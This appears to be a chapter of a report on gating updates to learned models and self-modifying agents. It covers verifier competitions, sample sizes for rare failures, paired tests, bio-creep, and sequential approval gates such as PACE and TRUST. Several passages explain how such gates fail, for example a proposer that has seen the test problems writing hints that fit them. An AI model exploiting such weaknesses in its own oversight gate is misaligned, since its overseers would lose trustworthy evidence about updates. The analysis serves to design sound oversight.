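Researchers hold a yearly competition in which each verifier gets the same problems and a time limit. The July 2026 round had 13 verifiers and 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), up from 25 sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

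| Problem set | Weights | Inputs | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences keep their label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice meets safety rules | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Slightly altered photo keeps its label | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Slightly altered photo keeps its label | 160 of 200 |
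| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Generated image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Photo with altered pixels keeps its label | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have clearly improved on the older problems. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

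The number of weights in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves a very small region to bound. The ViT networks are tiny transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, and their more complicated arithmetic is harder to bound. The ViT set also leaves out problems that a quick method could settle, so the result of 123 out of 200 understates what the tool can do on an ordinary sample.

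One problem set comes from image classifiers that Kaulen trained with a method meant to make proofs easier. On one task, a standard-width network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% that no small change to the pixels would make a correct answer wrong. A wider network classified 85.4% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the standard one. Those unsettled images could account for the whole gap in proven share. A gate that compared proven shares would reject the more accurate candidate, perhaps only because it is harder to analyse.

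Many of the competition's properties concern small changes to a particular input. Others are closer to what an operator would want to know, such as whether a network that controls a small drone will always bring it back to a stable state, or whether a network that plans the output of power stations stays within the limits of the grid. A new version of the competition's specification language can describe several networks in one property, which is needed to compare a candidate with the incumbent.

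### When the verifier is wrong

A gate that relies on a proof also relies on the program that produced it, and verifiers have bugs. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, in a set of problems designed to hide their counterexamples from the usual search methods.

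The count can miss false proofs, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer. They treat a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the ViT problems, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200, although it came tenth overall and the overall winner proved only 123. The people who proposed these problems had discarded nearly all those with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose an unsound verifier. The scores don't show whether ACT's extra 77 proofs are correct.

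Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round numbers when they run the network. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools reported 17 counterexamples. At least one problem therefore received both a proof and a counterexample. No tool lost points, since the rules allow this when the counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. In the one-unit example, the box of weights reaches the limit of exactly 1, which leaves no room for rounding. A careful operator would prove a slightly stricter property than needed, and would prove it for the version of the network that will run.

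Vibecheck, the tool in second place, settled 3,108 problems in the main track without a recorded error. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code. If verifiers are this easy to produce, an operator can run several on each candidate, though they may still share a mistake. The organisers eventually want every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. An operator deciding whether to approve a candidate would then need to trust only that program.

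### The cost of verifying a language model

Language models are much larger than these networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries a related method on GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights. GPT-2 turns each word or part of a word into a row of numbers, and the method tries to prove that the model's most likely next word stays the same when those numbers change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, it proved this for 20 of the 50 samples tested.

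Even these certificates are not proofs. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, which the researchers chose by looking for violations with random samples and deliberate attacks. A factor of 1.5 certified 54%, but some of those certificates were false. With a factor of 2, they found no violations in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence, but such checks can miss violations.

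The property also covers very little. A region this narrow around one prompt probably contains no other prompt, so the certificate doesn't apply if a user rephrases the question. It covers only one word of an answer that may have hundreds, each depending on those before it. Commercial models are many times larger than GPT-2, and the savings from reusing an earlier proof are far too small to make up for the difference in size.

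### Properties that nobody can write down

Even with faster computers, a second difficulty would remain, because the verifier needs regions A and B as sets of numbers. This works for ACAS Xu because its five inputs describe the positions and movements of aircraft, and its outputs are five possible pieces of advice. Nobody knows how to define a region that contains all harmful answers and no harmless ones. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else, so the text alone doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Honesty is even harder to define this way, since it depends on how an answer relates to the facts and to whatever the model represents internally as true.

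The safeNLP problems in the competition come closest to such a property. Casadio, Komendantskaya and their colleagues took two collections of sentences, one about whether a chatbot admits to being a machine and one about medical questions that could lead to harmful advice. A language model turned each sentence into 30 numbers. They then generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around all the resulting points, and asked whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. It did for 418 boxes and did not for 662.

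A "yes" means that the classifier gives those rewordings the same label. It doesn't prove that the label is right or that the box contains every way to ask the question. Some "no" answers may not matter, because a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proof's only definition of "harmful" comes from labels that people attached to examples, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

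Researchers who pursue formal guarantees point out that a useful proof doesn't have to define harm. Seshia and colleagues, for example, suggest a minimum-distance rule for cars. The safeNLP team suggests using a small verified network to screen what reaches a larger, unverified system. For a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, researchers placed an image generator in front of the network, so that input region A describes the aircraft's position and heading instead of pixels. Nine tools settled all 60 problems of this kind in 2026. Wei and Liu would shrink the task further by repeatedly verifying only the region around the current input as the system runs.

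Each of these depends on an assumption it does not prove. The taxiway proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and real cameras may produce others. A filter can be stable and still have learned the wrong idea of harm. The reply is most convincing where the system can do damage only through a few measurable actions, such as steering a vehicle or deleting a file, because a designer can then write a rule about the action. A chatbot that gives medical advice does damage through the text itself, so a gate has to rely on scored samples.

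## How much testing one candidate needs

The number of cases a gate needs depends mainly on how rare a failure it has to rule out. Common faults soon show up in a sample, but a short test will usually miss a fault that occurs once in a million uses, and even that rate may be unacceptable if the fault is serious.

### Ruling out a rare failure

Suppose an office agent tidies its user's files, and the operator allows it to delete a file the user still needs on at most 1 task in 1,000. If a candidate's true failure rate is p, it completes n independent tasks without a wrong deletion with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A candidate that fails on 1 task in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without a wrong deletion, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that the failure rate is below the limit. The chance of a clean run drops below 5% only at 2,995 tasks.

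The gate can therefore run 2,995 tasks and reject the candidate after a single wrong deletion. A candidate with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more then has at most a 5% chance of passing. For any other rate, the operator solves (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
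| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Extra confidence is fairly cheap, but every tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many trials.

The 95% limits the risk of false acceptance, which is how often a bad candidate passes the gate. It does not mean that a candidate that passed has a 95% chance of being good. If nearly all the candidates were bad, most of those that passed might be bad too.

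The zero-failure rule also often rejects good candidates. A candidate that fails on 1 task in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tasks without a failure. One that fails on 1 in 10,000 still has only a 74% chance. If the operator runs about 4,740 tasks and allows one failure, the risk of false acceptance stays at 5% and the second candidate's chance of passing rises to 92%. The operator has to choose between these rules before the test starts.

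### Where testing runs out

In the early 1990s, critical systems on civil aircraft commonly had to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. This was a reasonable requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They argue that no feasible test can show that software meets the requirement.

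In a model that assumes no prior opinion about a program, one that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without one. It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again, so for an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, an observer must first watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion with a different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers running a single copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

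Finding and fixing faults during the test does not help enough, because the frequent faults appear first and later ones take longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total running time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time between failures grew only 3.6-fold.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, but people tend to make mistakes in the same places. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Models trained on the same data probably share mistakes too. To show by testing that joint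 failures are rare enough, the operator would need about as many trials as for a single highly reliable system.

The statistical argument still holds up, since it depends only on how little can be learned from a failure-free run. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that proof did not yet give practically complete assurance for any problem, but the later verification of the seL4 kernel suggests that this was too pessimistic for small, well-defined programs.

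It is easier to run many tests on a learned model than on a flight computer. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system, but a mail provider can run three million messages through a spam filter in a short time. They also noted that someone must judge whether each answer is right. If a person takes ten seconds to label a message, three million messages take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. For many learned models, judging the answers will take far longer than producing them.

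Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can demonstrate that rate with about 30,000 failure-free trials, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the plant needs.

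### Testing two versions on the same cases

Often the gate only has to show whether the candidate is worse than the incumbent, which takes far fewer cases if both versions process the same ones.

In the mail provider's April test, the incumbent misfiled 21 of 10,000 legitimate messages and the candidate misfiled 24. Suppose both filters misfiled the same 15 messages, the incumbent alone misfiled another 6, and the candidate alone misfiled another 9. The 15 shared mistakes cancel, so only the other 15 add uncertainty to the difference. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is √(6 + 9), or about 3.9 messages. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed difference of 3 gives an upper 95% limit of about 9.4. This is just within the provider's margin of 10, although the limit is approximate with counts this small.

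If the provider had tested each filter on its own 10,000 messages, the chance variation in both counts would have added up. The standard error would have been √(21 + 24), or 6.7, and the upper limit about 14, so the provider could not have ruled out an unacceptable loss from the same scores. To match the paired test's precision, it would have needed three times as many messages, 30,000 for each filter, or 60,000 in total instead of 10,000.

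The saving is greatest when the two versions rarely disagree, and an operator can use the disagreement rate to plan the test. Renggli and others did this in ease.ml/ci, a system from 2019 that tests new versions of a model before they go into use. Suppose a gate must measure the difference in accuracy between two filters, with 95% confidence that the true difference is at most one percentage point below the measured one. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, works for filters of any accuracy. If the operator uses it to measure each accuracy separately to within half a point, the test needs

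n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 74,000 labelled messages.

If the filters disagree on at most 4% of messages, Bennett's inequality, a sharper formula, reduces the number of test messages needed to about 2,600. Only the hundred or so messages on which the filters disagree need labels, because the rest cannot affect the difference between them. Some of this reduction comes from pairing, and some comes from the fact that a usually correct filter's results vary less than the first formula allows for.

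A paired test measures only the candidate's quality relative to the incumbent's. The 15 messages that both filters misfile do not count against the candidate, so the standard is low when the incumbent is poor. Pairing also does not reduce the testing needed for a failure so rare that neither version shows it in the sample. In that case, the operator needs the zero-failure count again.

### The mileage problem for driverless cars

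In 2016, Kalra and Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. *Certified Control* (2021) reports their estimate as 275 million miles without a fatal accident, for 95% confidence. This figure follows from the zero-failure formula, since the US rate for 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles.

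A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If the company released new software every month and restarted the count each time, it would need about 15,000 cars driving around the clock to finish before the next release. By 2020, Waymo, a driverless-car company, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Simulated miles are cheap enough to repeat for each release, but they support the claim only to the extent that the simulator produces the same kinds of dangerous situations as real roads, about as often.

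It therefore matters a good deal whether the incumbent's miles can count towards the candidate's approval.

### Whether the incumbent's record counts

IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, so a changed successor gets no credit for its predecessor's record. Caution is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. They see only one way to gain confidence in a fix, which is to run the software for a long time afterwards. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) calls the standard's rule too harsh. A small change can ruin reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record should still count as some evidence.

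Starting again from zero after engineers repair a candidate that failed in testing can also be too lenient, because the new count leaves out the failure as well as the earlier successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep both in the count and assume that the repair made no difference.

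Bayesian statistics lets an assessor give partial credit for earlier evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it as test results come in. Nobody can justify a complete prior for a complicated system. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

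Salako and colleagues apply this to a single version of a driverless car. The assessor is 90% confident that it causes at most one fatal accident in 10 billion miles, and wants to be 95% confident that it causes at most one in 100 million. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% of probability lies just above the limit. The odds that the car is acceptable are then 9 to 1, and they have to reach 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a fatal accident multiplies the odds by about e^(0.99 × 10⁻⁸ × n), so they reach 19 to 1 after 75.5 million miles. The zero-failure formula requires 300 million miles for the same limit. The reduction depends entirely on the initial 90% confidence, which the assessor has to justify with other evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests that some of this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems,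 such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means.

To count an incumbent's evidence toward a candidate, the assessor assigns a probability φ to the candidate being no worse than the incumbent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through an easier case, in which the car stays the same and the season changes from winter to summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the guaranteed confidence that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Including 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as another 120 summer scenarios would. The method does not yet cover changes to the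 software.

When the system itself changes, the wording of the assessor's belief matters. Under some of the assumptions that Salako and colleagues examine, a longer failure-free record for the incumbent eventually lowers confidence in the candidate, starting at around 500 million miles. By then the incumbent is probably extremely safe, so "no worse than the incumbent" is a much more demanding claim than it was when the assessor made it. The assessor's doubts about the change might apply precisely when the incumbent is very safe, and the conservative calculation assumes that they do.

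Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect by requiring a stronger belief, that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent with probability φ whatever the incumbent's true failure rate is. Confidence in the candidate then rises with the incumbent's record, but it levels off at φ if the candidate is untested. With φ at 95%, even a billion failure-free miles by the incumbent give no more than 95% confidence in an untested candidate.

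The stronger belief is reasonable when engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the system from doing something dangerous. It is much harder to defend for a retrained network, because most of the weights may have changed. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that a modification made to improve performance need not improve safety.

An operator might instead estimate φ from earlier updates. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for somebody who began with no opinion. By this formula, an operator would need 18 harmless updates in a row to put φ at 95%. The operator would also have to know that all 18 were harmless, which itself takes a lot of testing, and that the next update resembles them.

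The incumbent's record is more directly useful for deciding how long to keep it in service. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate the probability that a system gets through a limited future period without a mishap. If the assessor began 90% confident that the system had no dangerous fault, a year without a mishap supports about 94% confidence that the next five years will also be free of mishaps, for a fleet of constant size. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but frequent enough to appear in those five years. If the assessor began only 50% confident, which is more realistic for a learned model, a year without a mishap supports 95% confidence for only about the next ten weeks. This kind of calculation suits a hold well, provided that conditions do not drift.

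Companies consider more than mileage when they approve releases. Waymo's 2025 paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, treats approval as a judgement about the risk that remains in a particular candidate, and sets out several criteria for making it. This seems unavoidable given the arithmetic, but it means the decision rests partly on judgements that no sample size can back up.

### What the count leaves out

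The formulas assume that each trial is an independent draw from the situations the system will meet. If the office agent's 3,000 test tasks all come from the folders of 30 people, they may carry little more information than 30 tasks would. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, in long tests, assuming independence can give the most optimistic result consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Without that assumption, conservative confidence grows more slowly, reaches a peak and then falls, even if the system never fails. It falls because a very long run of successes might also mean that the tests are all alike.

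A sample may miss a situation. If one task in 10,000 involves a shared folder with unusual permissions, a test of 2,995 tasks has a 74% chance of including no such task. The candidate could fail on all tasks of this kind and still pass the test. As with the small bank's messages, the average would not show a fault that a few users meet every day. The operator can sample rare situations separately and set a limit for each, but only after somebody has thought of them.

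A low failure rate on ordinary messages gives little protection against an attacker who searches for failures. A spammer can try thousands of wordings, find one that the filter lets through, and send it to every customer. A wording that made up one message in a million during the test may make up a large share of the mail the next week. The operator needs either a proof that covers a whole region of inputs or testers who search as hard as the attacker will.

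The count also includes only the failures that the scorer notices. If the scorer notices half of the wrong deletions, 2,995 tasks without a recorded failure rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 500 or higher, instead of 1 in 1,000 or higher. If the scorer checks only for deleted files and the agent emails files to the wrong person, the test will record no failures however many tasks it includes.

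## What happens when many candidates are tested in turn

A gate with a low error rate on each candidate can still produce several errors in a year. Suppose an operator tests 20 worthless candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, each test gets an error rate of 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false acceptance back to just under 5%. Each test must then be longer. For the office agent that may wrongly delete a file on at most 1 task in 1,000, the required failure-free run grows from 2,995 tasks to 5,989. Longer tests also reject more good candidates. An agent that fails on 1 task in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing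 the shorter test and a 55% chance of passing the longer one. The correction also requires the operator to know the number of candidates in advance, but an agent that keeps generating changes to itself may produce hundreds, with no planned end.

### Reusing the test set

These figures assume a fresh sample for every candidate. Many operators have only one set of labelled tasks and use it every time.

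A high score on a small test is partly luck. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and each of 20 candidates would solve 70% of such tasks in the long run. Chance typically moves a score by 4 or 5 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 78. An operator who picks that one expects a gain of 8 points but gets none. This is the optimizer's curse, a term that *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents that edit their own instructions. The winner would score about 70 on a fresh sample of tasks, but it may well repeat its lucky score if it is retested on the same 100.

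The problem gets worse when scores on the test set guide the choice of the next candidate. The proposer learns which tasks the last version failed and writes a change to fix them. Some of these changes are real improvements, but others are special rules that fit, for example, three of the test tasks and raise the score by three points without helping users. After enough rounds, the test tasks in effect become training data. The 5% error rate no longer holds, because it applies only to a candidate chosen without seeing the sample.

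*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) considers the usual remedies and finds them all awkward for an agent that runs unattended. Enlarging the test set reduces noise only with the square root of its size, while the number of comparisons keeps growing. The Bonferroni correction requires knowing the total number of comparisons in advance. A fresh sample for each round would solve the problem, but an agent rarely has a steady supply of new labelled tasks. The mail provider has one, because its users receive new mail every day.

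### How a series of acceptable changes goes wrong

A long series of promotions can end badly even with fresh data and perfect tests. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied this problem in response to the FDA's discussion paper of the same year. The FDA had proposed that a manufacturer could agree on a protocol with it in advance and then release updates without asking again. The proposal did not specify the protocol, so Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies, which are rules for deciding from incoming patient data which candidates to promote.

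The analysis assumes that the manufacturer may propose any change, including harmful ones. Well-meaning engineers might simplify a model to make it cheaper, or train it on patients who turn out to be unrepresentative. A company may also want to change a model without improving it, because rivals find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing, and a supposedly new version may sell better.

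A diagnostic model has at least two scores that matter. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. Write mₖ(f) for the score of version f on measure k, and εₖ for the non-inferiority margin on that measure. A change from f to f′ is acceptable if

mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every k, and mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one k.

The candidate may therefore do slightly worse on one measure if it does better on another, but a series of acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% in its maker's evaluation. Suppose the allowed loss is 5 points, one update takes the program to 83% and 90%, and the next takes it to 84% and 86%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but the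 second is 3 points worse than the original on both measures. After ten such pairs of updates, the program would have a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 59%, which is not much better than guessing.

This gradual decline is called bio-creep. The name comes from drug trials, where a new drug may be slightly worse than the drug it is compared with, which was itself slightly worse than an earlier one. No false acceptance occurred in the example, and even a test on a million patients would have passed every update. The decline happened because each update was compared only with the version before it.

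### Approval policies compared

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies, with a margin of 5 points on both measures. One policy approves everything, and another never updates. Two use simple tests at a 5% error rate, one comparing candidates with the latest approved version and the other with the first. The remaining two control errors over a series of decisions.

One of these, called BAC after "bad approval count", counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved before it. A candidate must therefore pass a test against every earlier approved version. The policy runs these tests from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. To be approved, a bad candidate must pass the test against the first version relative to which it is unacceptable, so its chance of approval is no higher than that test's error rate. The policy can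 therefore use the same error rate for every test.

BAC also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, set in the simulations to 0.2 over 15 time steps. Each candidate uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the candidate leaves the window. Dividing the allowance evenly among 15 candidates gives each an error rate of about 1.3%. If the window covered the whole future, no part of the allowance would become available again, and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing.

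The other error-controlled policy, BABR, is more lenient toward manufacturers who make real progress. It limits the ratio of bad approvals to benchmarks, so each new benchmark permits more bad approvals. A benchmark is an approved version that has passed a test of superiority over the previous benchmark, with no margin. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier, but a manufacturer could inflate that number by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

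Both policies test a candidate only on patient data that arrive after its submission, which avoids the reuse problem. The table gives the specificity of the version in service at the end of each simulation, averaged over 50 runs. BABR's results were close to BAC's in every simulation.

| Simulation | Approve everything | Test against latest | Test against first | BAC | Never update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
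| Candidates slowly get worse | – | 0.719 | 0.778 | 0.781 | 0.787 |
| Candidates improve, then alternate | 0.712 | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.799 | 0.697 |
| Retraining on growing data | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.958 | 0.954 | 0.688 |
| Large improvements | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.681 |
| Ranking of versions changes over time | – | – | – | 0.632 | 0.772 |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between candidates. Testing each candidate against the latest version let about nine changes through in 200 steps and ended at 0.719. BAC let about one through and ended at 0.781, slightly below the 0.787 from never updating.

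Never updating did well in the first simulation only because every candidate was part of a decline. In the second simulation, candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Never updating ended at 0.697, the worst result, while BAC and testing against the latest version both reached about 0.80. Testing against the first version did poorly because that version was weak. Once candidates were much better than it, they could get much worse and still pass, and the policy changed versions more than 40 times in 100 steps.

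Testing against the latest version had the best final result in this simulation, so it isn't always a poor choice. It fails when candidates tend to get worse in small steps, and an operator can't count on knowing in advance whether they will. BAC protects against this with moderate extra work. The operator must keep every approved version in working order and run them all on the new cases, but labelling is the expensive part, and every version can use the same labels.

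BAC is also slower to approve good changes. In the retraining simulation, every policy that allowed updates ended with a specificity of about 0.955, but the average over the whole run was 0.928 for approving everything and 0.858 for BAC. With large improvements, the averages were 0.790 for approving everything and 0.753 for BAC.

The last row of the table shows a more serious failure. Feng and colleagues let the performance of each version rise and fall in a wave. When all versions rose and fell together, BAC did as well as never updating. They then shifted the waves so that a candidate that was worse on average was sometimes better than the incumbent. BAC approved some of these candidates while they were performing better, and ended at 0.632, against 0.772 with no updates. The final figures exaggerate the damage because the runs happened to end when the original version was doing well, but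 BAC still did worse when averaged over the whole run, at 0.687 against 0.711. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is fairly stable before using either error-controlled policy, which limits the use of both under drift.

The simulations also assume that the patient data are representative and the labels are available. For a blood test that predicts cancer, the diagnosis that shows whether a prediction was right may take up to 30 months, and the prediction itself may change how doctors treat the patient. Feng and colleagues doubt that any fully automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good changes quickly. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

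### Betting on the candidate

Several gates from 2026 are for agents that rewrite their own prompts, instructions or workflows while the underlying model's weights stay fixed. These changes are easy to generate, so candidates arrive quickly, but the agent usually has only a small set of tasks to test them on. ZayxShawn's PACE is a good first example because its test fits in a few lines of code.

PACE is a paired test, so it counts only the decisive tasks, on which exactly one version succeeds. The gate treats the test as a series of bets on the candidate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half its current wealth on each decisive task. A win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

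Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26. If the candidate loses once, it needs ten wins, since 0.5 × 1.5⁹ is only 19.2. With two losses it needs 11 wins, and with three it needs 13.

The threshold of 20 corresponds to an error rate of 1 in 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each decisive task with a probability of at most one half. The average multiplier is then at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so expected wealth never rises above 1. Wealth can't be negative, so if it reached 20 in more than 5% of cases, its average would have to exceed 1. Ville's inequality extends this argument to the highest value wealth ever reaches. The tester can therefore check the result after every task and stop at any point, whereas an ordinary significance test passes too many bad candidates if the tester checks repeatedly and stops at the first good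 result.

The fixed stake makes the gate weak at detecting small improvements. Wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the decisive tasks. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but its wealth tends to shrink, so it will probably fail however long the test runs. With a stake of one fifth, its wealth would tend to grow, but it would need roughly 150 decisive tasks to reach 20.

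ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, that solved school mathematics problems. The gate reused the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn checked its decisions on a separate set of 120. For comparison, a greedy gate decided by the raw score on the same 40.

In one experiment, the agent started with a deliberately harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. The greedy gate accepted three or more changes per run, and 30–42% of them brought no gain on the separate problems. In each of the five runs, PACE accepted only the one real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, both gates raised accuracy by 57 percentage points. With the largest model, accuracy rose 74 points under PACE and 54 under the greedy gate, but the greedy results varied too much between runs for ZayxShawn to claim a higher average for PACE. PACE also needed about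 18% fewer evaluations, because it could stop early. When the harmful instruction was milder and the available gain was about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy gate gained all 18, although 17% of the greedy gate's changes were harmful.

In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models picked their words partly at random, so scores fluctuated. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Of these, 72–100% brought no gain, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted at most one change in three runs for each model. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so using any proper test instead of the greedy rule provides much of the benefit.

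The guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If 20 bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance of accepting at least one is again 64%. The guarantee also assumes that a candidate with no real advantage has at most an even chance of winning each decisive task, whatever happened on the earlier ones. A proposer that has seen the 40 problems can violate this assumption, for instance by writing hints that fit eight of them. ZayxShawn does not claim to have proved anything about the effect of reusing problems over a whole run, and leaves that to experiment.

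### Limiting the share of bad updates in a whole run

A stricter gate could be designed to prevent even one false acceptance in a whole run. Gao and colleagues describe the Statistical Gödel Machine, a 2025 design, as using statistical tests for this purpose. They ran two versions of it alongside their own gate, TRUST. Each version spread a total permitted error rate of 50% over 30 rounds, with 12.5% for the first and 0.4% for the last.

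Each test had at most 40 tasks, which made this stricter than it sounds. One version used Hoeffding's inequality, which required a candidate to outscore the incumbent by about 32 percentage points in the first round and 52 in the last. In 30 runs of 30 rounds each, that version accepted three updates and the other accepted none. Larger tests would have helped both versions, so the result reflects the small size of the tests more than the design.

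TRUST allows some false acceptances but limits their share. Gao and colleagues define the false evolution rate as

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of updates that the gate accepts in a run, and F is how many of those are worse than the incumbent by at least the margin ε. The operator sets a budget for this rate. In the experiments it was 30%, with a margin of 10 percentage points.

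By default, TRUST divides the budget evenly among the 30 rounds, so each round's share is 1%. The error rate for a round is its share multiplied by one more than the number of updates accepted so far, up to a ceiling. The first round has an error rate of 1%, and the candidate's wealth must reach 100. After four acceptances, the error rate is 5%, and a wealth of 20 is enough. A mistake on the next update would be one of five acceptances, so it would add a fifth as much to the false evolution rate as a mistake on the first.

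Before a round's test begins, a language model can read the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds, then raise or lower that round's share of the budget. If it misjudges a candidate, it may waste some of the budget, but the limit on the false evolution rate still holds.

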